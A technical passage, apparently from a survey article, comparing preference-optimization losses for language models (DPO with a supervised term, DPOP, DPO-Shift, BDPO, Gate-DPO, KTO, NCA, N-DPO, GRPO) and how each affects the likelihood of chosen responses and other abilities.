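|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 6.97 |
| Rejected response falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

At the two smaller weights, crushing the rejected response still pays better than doubling the chosen one.

These maps describe a loss, not a trained model. The paper also includes a training run with α = 1, in which Qwen 0.5B's probabilities for the chosen responses rose towards 1 and the model moved much further from the reference model than under two rival methods. But that run made 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, which encourages memorisation under any loss that rewards copying.

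Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B using DPO with the supervised term at weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A weight of 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0, raising the length-corrected win rate from 24.3% without the term to 26.1%, while the uncorrected rate stayed at 21.9%. They picked the weight and reported the result on the same benchmark, so even this small gain is probably slightly overstated.

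Much of the gap between the best weight of 0.03 and the value of 1 that Pang and colleagues used for mathematics comes from the scale of the two losses. Yuan, Yu and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the supervised and DPO terms were then about equal at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so their supervised loss must have started near 1.4, which is plausible for an average over tokens but far too small for a sum over a whole response. For a 500-token response and β = 0.01, the value in their closest comparisons, a weight of 0.03 adds about 1% to the initial upward push. The recipe of Pang and colleagues adds 4%, so a 33-fold difference in α produces only about a threefold difference in the added push.

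The same experiment casts doubt on whether the absolute level is the main problem in conversation. Yuan, Yu and colleagues' own method, HyPO, reached 28.8%. It addresses pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. DPO's update on such a pair shrinks as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose the log-likelihood of the chosen response is 3 below that of the rejected one under the reference model and 1 below it under the policy. With β = 1, the factor that scales DPO's update has already dropped to 0.12. HyPO calculates this factor as if the reference model gave both responses the same probability, which keeps it at 0.73. HyPO gained more than the supervised term even though its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods and doesn't constrain their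 absolute level.

### Damage outside the preference data

Keeping the chosen responses likely does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using DPO with a supervised term. Most pairs set a detailed answer of about 200 words against a shorter version without its numbers, dates and section references. The others set a correct tool call against one that named the wrong tool. Both terms of the loss were averages over tokens, and α and β were both 0.5. After eight runs with different random seeds, average accuracy had changed as follows:

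| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company's ticker, a section and a date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

On the sorting task, the eight runs ended with accuracies between 49% and 77%. Some of the wrong answers were categories that did not exist, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These invented labels fell from about 20% of answers midway through training to 11% at the end, while wrong choices among the real categories kept rising, to 26%.

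The supervised term worked by the usual measure, since the chosen responses were about as likely after training as before. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. But the correct category labels, which did not appear in any preference pair, lost 1.47 log units per token, or about three quarters of their probability per token.

Yuan did not run the same training without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether the term limited the damage or caused part of it, though both are plausible. With these settings, the supervised gradient on each token of the chosen response started at twice the DPO gradient and was about a thousand times as large once the margin reached 7. Most of the supervised gradient trained the model to write long prose, whereas the sorting task requires a single label. Yuan also tested only one small model and updated only 0.03% of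 its parameters.

### Imitating flawed or unfamiliar outputs

A chosen response only has to be preferred to the one it is paired with. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote a pair from UltraFeedback where the prompt asks the model to select female or male, and both responses are "Female." The two halves of the DPO gradient cancel on this pair, so the model learns nothing from it under DPO. The supervised term still trains the model to answer "Female", whether or not that is right.

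The same problem arises when both responses are worse than what the model would have written itself. With DPO, the model can still learn from the contrast, for example that the better of two weak essays cites its evidence, but the supervised term also pulls the model towards writing like that weak essay. A dataset that helped an older model may therefore hold back a stronger one when the loss includes this term.

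When the chosen responses come from another author, the supervised term can push the model strongly towards that author's style. The push on a token is 1 minus the token's probability, so it is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. If a correct solution has 130 tokens of the first kind and 20 of the second, the 20 unexpected tokens receive 73% of the total push. Some of them may contain the key idea, but others just reflect the author's taste in phrasing or layout.

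Imitating only the model's own checked outputs, as Iterative RPO does, reduces these costs, but that option disappears when the model rarely succeeds.

### Changing the balance between the two pushes

Several other remedies keep the form of the DPO loss but push the chosen response up more strongly than they push the rejected one down. Plain DPO fixes the ratio of the upward push to the downward push at 1. According to the entanglement formula, a small step raises the chosen response's probability if this ratio exceeds ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ / ‖g⁺‖².

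DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only while the chosen response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a constant f, usually a little below 1. *Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded DPO (BDPO), which limits how much a model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, shrinks the rejected term once the rejected response is improbable.

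In the table, r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the two responses, and each loss is −log σ of the quantity in the middle column. The supervised term is added outside the −log σ. The factor k = β · σ(−margin) scales the DPO gradient.

| Method | Quantity in the loss | Upward push divided by downward push |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | r⁺ − r⁻ | 1 |
| DPO with supervised term | r⁺ − r⁻ | 1 + α/k |
| DPOP | r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺) | 1 + λ if r⁺ is negative, otherwise 1 |
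| DPO-Shift | r⁺ − f · r⁻ | 1/f |
| BDPO | r⁺ − β log( λ · π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) + 1 − λ ) | 1 + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻) / ( λ · π(y⁻) ) |
| Gate-DPO | r⁺ − g · r⁻ | 1/g |

DPOP with λ = 5 makes the upward push on the chosen response six times the downward push on the rejected one as soon as the chosen response drops below its starting likelihood. Above that level, DPOP is the same as DPO. *Rethinking DPO* objects that the model can still make the loss small by lowering only the rejected response's probability. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of −1 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one gives a loss of 0.005, so the penalty has little effect. In a small network with four prompts, DPOP stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but one stayed almost exactly where it started, and on some prompts outputs outside the pair still gained probability.

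**BDPO** replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. At λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most β log 2 to the margin in the loss, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1. Any increase beyond that has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

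The bound also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability if the loss on its pair never rises. In that case, the quantity in the loss starts at zero and never falls below it. Since the rejected response contributes at most 0.07 to that quantity, r⁺ cannot fall below −0.07, which corresponds to about half of the reference probability. The proof covers only training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

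For long outputs, BDPO soon comes close to supervised fine-tuning. If each of 500 tokens in the rejected response becomes 1% less likely, the response's probability falls to 0.7% of its reference value, and the upward push is then about 150 times as strong as the downward one.

*Rethinking DPO* compares these methods on IFEval, after training on UltraFeedback, and on GSM8K, after training on UltraInteract:

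| Score | DPO | DPO with supervised term | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

BDPO has the highest score in every row, but each score comes from one training run, and the GSM8K scores have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The supervised term gave no benefit on GSM8K, where Pang and colleagues had measured a gain of 11 points with the model's own solutions. The solutions in UltraInteract come from other models, so this result is slight evidence that the term may not help with such data, at least for a model this weak.

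**DPO-Shift.** Yang and colleagues prove that weakening the rejected term involves a trade-off. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen response's log-likelihood by an amount proportional to (1 − f) · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, and changes a smoothed measure of how well the implicit rewards rank the pair by an amount proportional to (1 − f) · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² ). On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the first amount was positive for 71% of pairs and the second was negative for 82%. For most pairs, a DPO-Shift step therefore leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would, but the ranking worse.

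Llama 3 8B was trained with many values of f. At f = 0.95, the model gave the tokens of held-out chosen responses an average probability of about 0.22, compared with 0.05 under DPO. The higher likelihood did not improve its conversation, as it scored 6.44 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 6.51. The best constant value, f = 0.9, scored 6.74, while f = 0.5 scored 6.12. At f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

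A constant f weakens the push on every rejected response, including those the model could still learn much from. Similarly, Oh and colleagues found that halving the penalty on all wrong solutions in mathematics slightly lowered accuracy.

**Gate-DPO.** Mouiche and Bahi choose the strength separately for each pair, and update it as the model changes. In one version, they compute the average probability s of the rejected response's tokens (a geometric mean) and set

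g = σ( 50 · ( s − 0.10 ) )

The gate g is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. Training treats g as a constant when computing gradients, so it does not push the model to lower the loss by changing g. The smaller rejected term also makes the quantity in the loss grow more slowly, which keeps the upward push on the chosen response from fading.

The table compares how Gate-DPO, DPO-Shift and two older methods, IPO and Cal-DPO, changed Pythia-410M's log-likelihoods on conversations from Anthropic-HH. IPO uses a squared loss to push the margin towards a fixed value, while Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

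| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO does almost as well as the gate on the chosen responses, which suggests that setting a fixed target for the rewards can be enough. The comparison does not include the supervised term, and it provides little evidence about the quality of the text. GPT-4 and a newer judge model rated outputs from gated models as better in 52% to 69% of cases, but on only 30 prompts.

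The threshold of 0.10 makes this version of the gate a poor fit for a model's own mathematics solutions. If the tokens of a wrong 150-token solution have an average probability of 0.8, its log-likelihood must fall by 312 before s reaches 0.10. The gate would stay open throughout an ordinary training run, even though the wrong solution shares many steps with correct ones. Mouiche and Bahi also offer a version that uses the least likely tenth of the tokens, which could close sooner because a few tokens may fall much further than others.

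### Scoring each response separately

KTO and NCA, the two alternatives that outscored DPO in most of the Eurus comparisons, abandon the margin altogether. NCA uses the loss

L_NCA = −log σ(r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁻)

The first term raises the implicit reward of the chosen response, and the second keeps it from growing without limit. Their sum is lowest at r⁺ = log 2, or about 0.69. The third term lowers the implicit reward of the rejected response.

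KTO assigns a chosen response a loss of 1 − σ(r⁺ − z) and a rejected one a loss of 1 − σ(z − r⁻), where z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Because neither term contains both responses, KTO does not need pairs. A developer can label each attempt at a task as a success or a failure and train on all of them.

Both losses distinguish the two earlier policies that had the same margin of 1 at β = 0.1. For simplicity, z is zero here.

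| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected response | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| NCA loss | 1.20 | 1.84 |
| KTO loss | 0.76 | 0.89 |

For the second policy, whose chosen response has become very unlikely, NCA's upward push is 19 times its downward push, while KTO's upward push is only about twice its downward push. KTO's push on a chosen response is greatest when the reward equals z and weakens as the reward moves away from z in either direction, so it does little to raise the likelihood of a response that has already become very unlikely. At a reward of −5, the push is less than 3% of its maximum.

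The advantage in reasoning does not carry over to general conversation. Yuan, Yu and colleagues found that KTO had a lower length-corrected win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 for all four models they compared. Three of the gaps were less than one percentage point, but on a Mistral 7B model KTO scored 12.9% and DPO 22.6%. This pattern is consistent with absolute rewards mattering mainly where few answers are correct, although the two sets of experiments also used different data.

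### Holding the pair's combined probability steady

The supervised term always rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen response. Im and colleagues instead penalise any change in the combined probability of the two responses. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

λ · ( log( (p⁺ + p⁻) / (p_ref⁺ + p_ref⁻) ) )²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are average probabilities per token. If the sum has fallen since training began, the gradient of this penalty pushes both responses up, and if the sum has risen, it pushes both down. In either case, the response with the higher average probability carries more weight in the gradient.

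Because the penalty uses per-token averages, it does not preserve the pair's actual probability. Suppose each response has 500 tokens with an average probability of 0.80, and training lowers the average for the rejected response to 0.78. The penalty is zero if the average for the chosen response rises to 0.82, yet the chosen response as a whole has become about 230,000 times as likely. The penalty does discourage a fall in both responses at once, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

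With this penalty, the likelihood of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback stayed roughly constant throughout training. Im and colleagues report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and over 9% on general benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They also looked at which tokens cause the fall under DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst-affected token in a response typically lost about 10. So a single token can make a chosen response thousands of times less likely, while the other tokens stay about as likely as before. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's outputs while making its training examples less likely.

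The gradient with respect to a token's own score is at most ten times as large for a very unlikely token as for one with probability 0.9. Im and colleagues overstate this effect when they argue that improbable tokens dominate the gradient because it contains the inverse of each token's probability. The gradient of the probability itself shrinks in proportion to the probability, so the two factors cancel.

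### Choosing different pairs

Filtering leaves the DPO loss unchanged and removes the pairs on which raising the likelihood of the preferred response interferes most with lowering that of the other. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got a similar benefit from a dataset with more varied responses. They replaced the models' own outputs with responses from many different models, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. DPO then raised the likelihood of the preferred responses, and the models kept their tendency to refuse.

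It is much less clear whether filtering out similar pairs works for reasoning. The filter would tend to discard pairs in which a correct and an incorrect solution differ only at the mistake, and those pairs show most precisely what went wrong. Lin and Han built their dataset from such minimally corrected solutions, and changed the loss instead of dropping the pairs.

Discarding 95% of the data is also easier to accept when the aim is to strengthen one habit a model already has. An agent that must learn many different actions would lose most of its examples of them.

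### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

When a program can check answers, reinforcement learning avoids preference pairs entirely. The model attempts each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the average reward, which for a given problem is simply the total probability of all correct outputs:

∇ Σ_correct π(y|x) = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

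R(y) is the reward of a sampled output y. The left side sums over every correct output, so it doesn't depend on any particular wording. If probability moves to a wrong answer, the model will start to produce that answer, and later updates will lower its probability.

In practice, each update relies on a few samples, and the same interference can return. GRPO samples a group of attempts and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two correct attempts out of eight, each correct attempt has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weights sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes are equal in total, as they are in DPO. If a valid step appears in one correct attempt and five wrong ones, its net weight is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and the update makes it less likely.

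Deng and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. During GRPO training on mathematics, the likelihood of correct answers sometimes rose only slightly or fell. They named this lazy likelihood displacement and traced it to the equal penalty on every token of a wrong answer. Reducing the penalty on the tokens where it most lowered the likelihood of correct answers improved accuracy in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

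The effect need not ruin training, since the experiments with negative reinforcement raised accuracy by penalising wrong answers alone.

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer in 85% of cases. All the rewards are then equal, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. A supervised loss on a known solution still gives it something to learn. This may partly explain why *Agentic-DPO*, which imitates expert actions, slightly outscored GRPO on customer service tasks without having the model attempt whole tasks during training.
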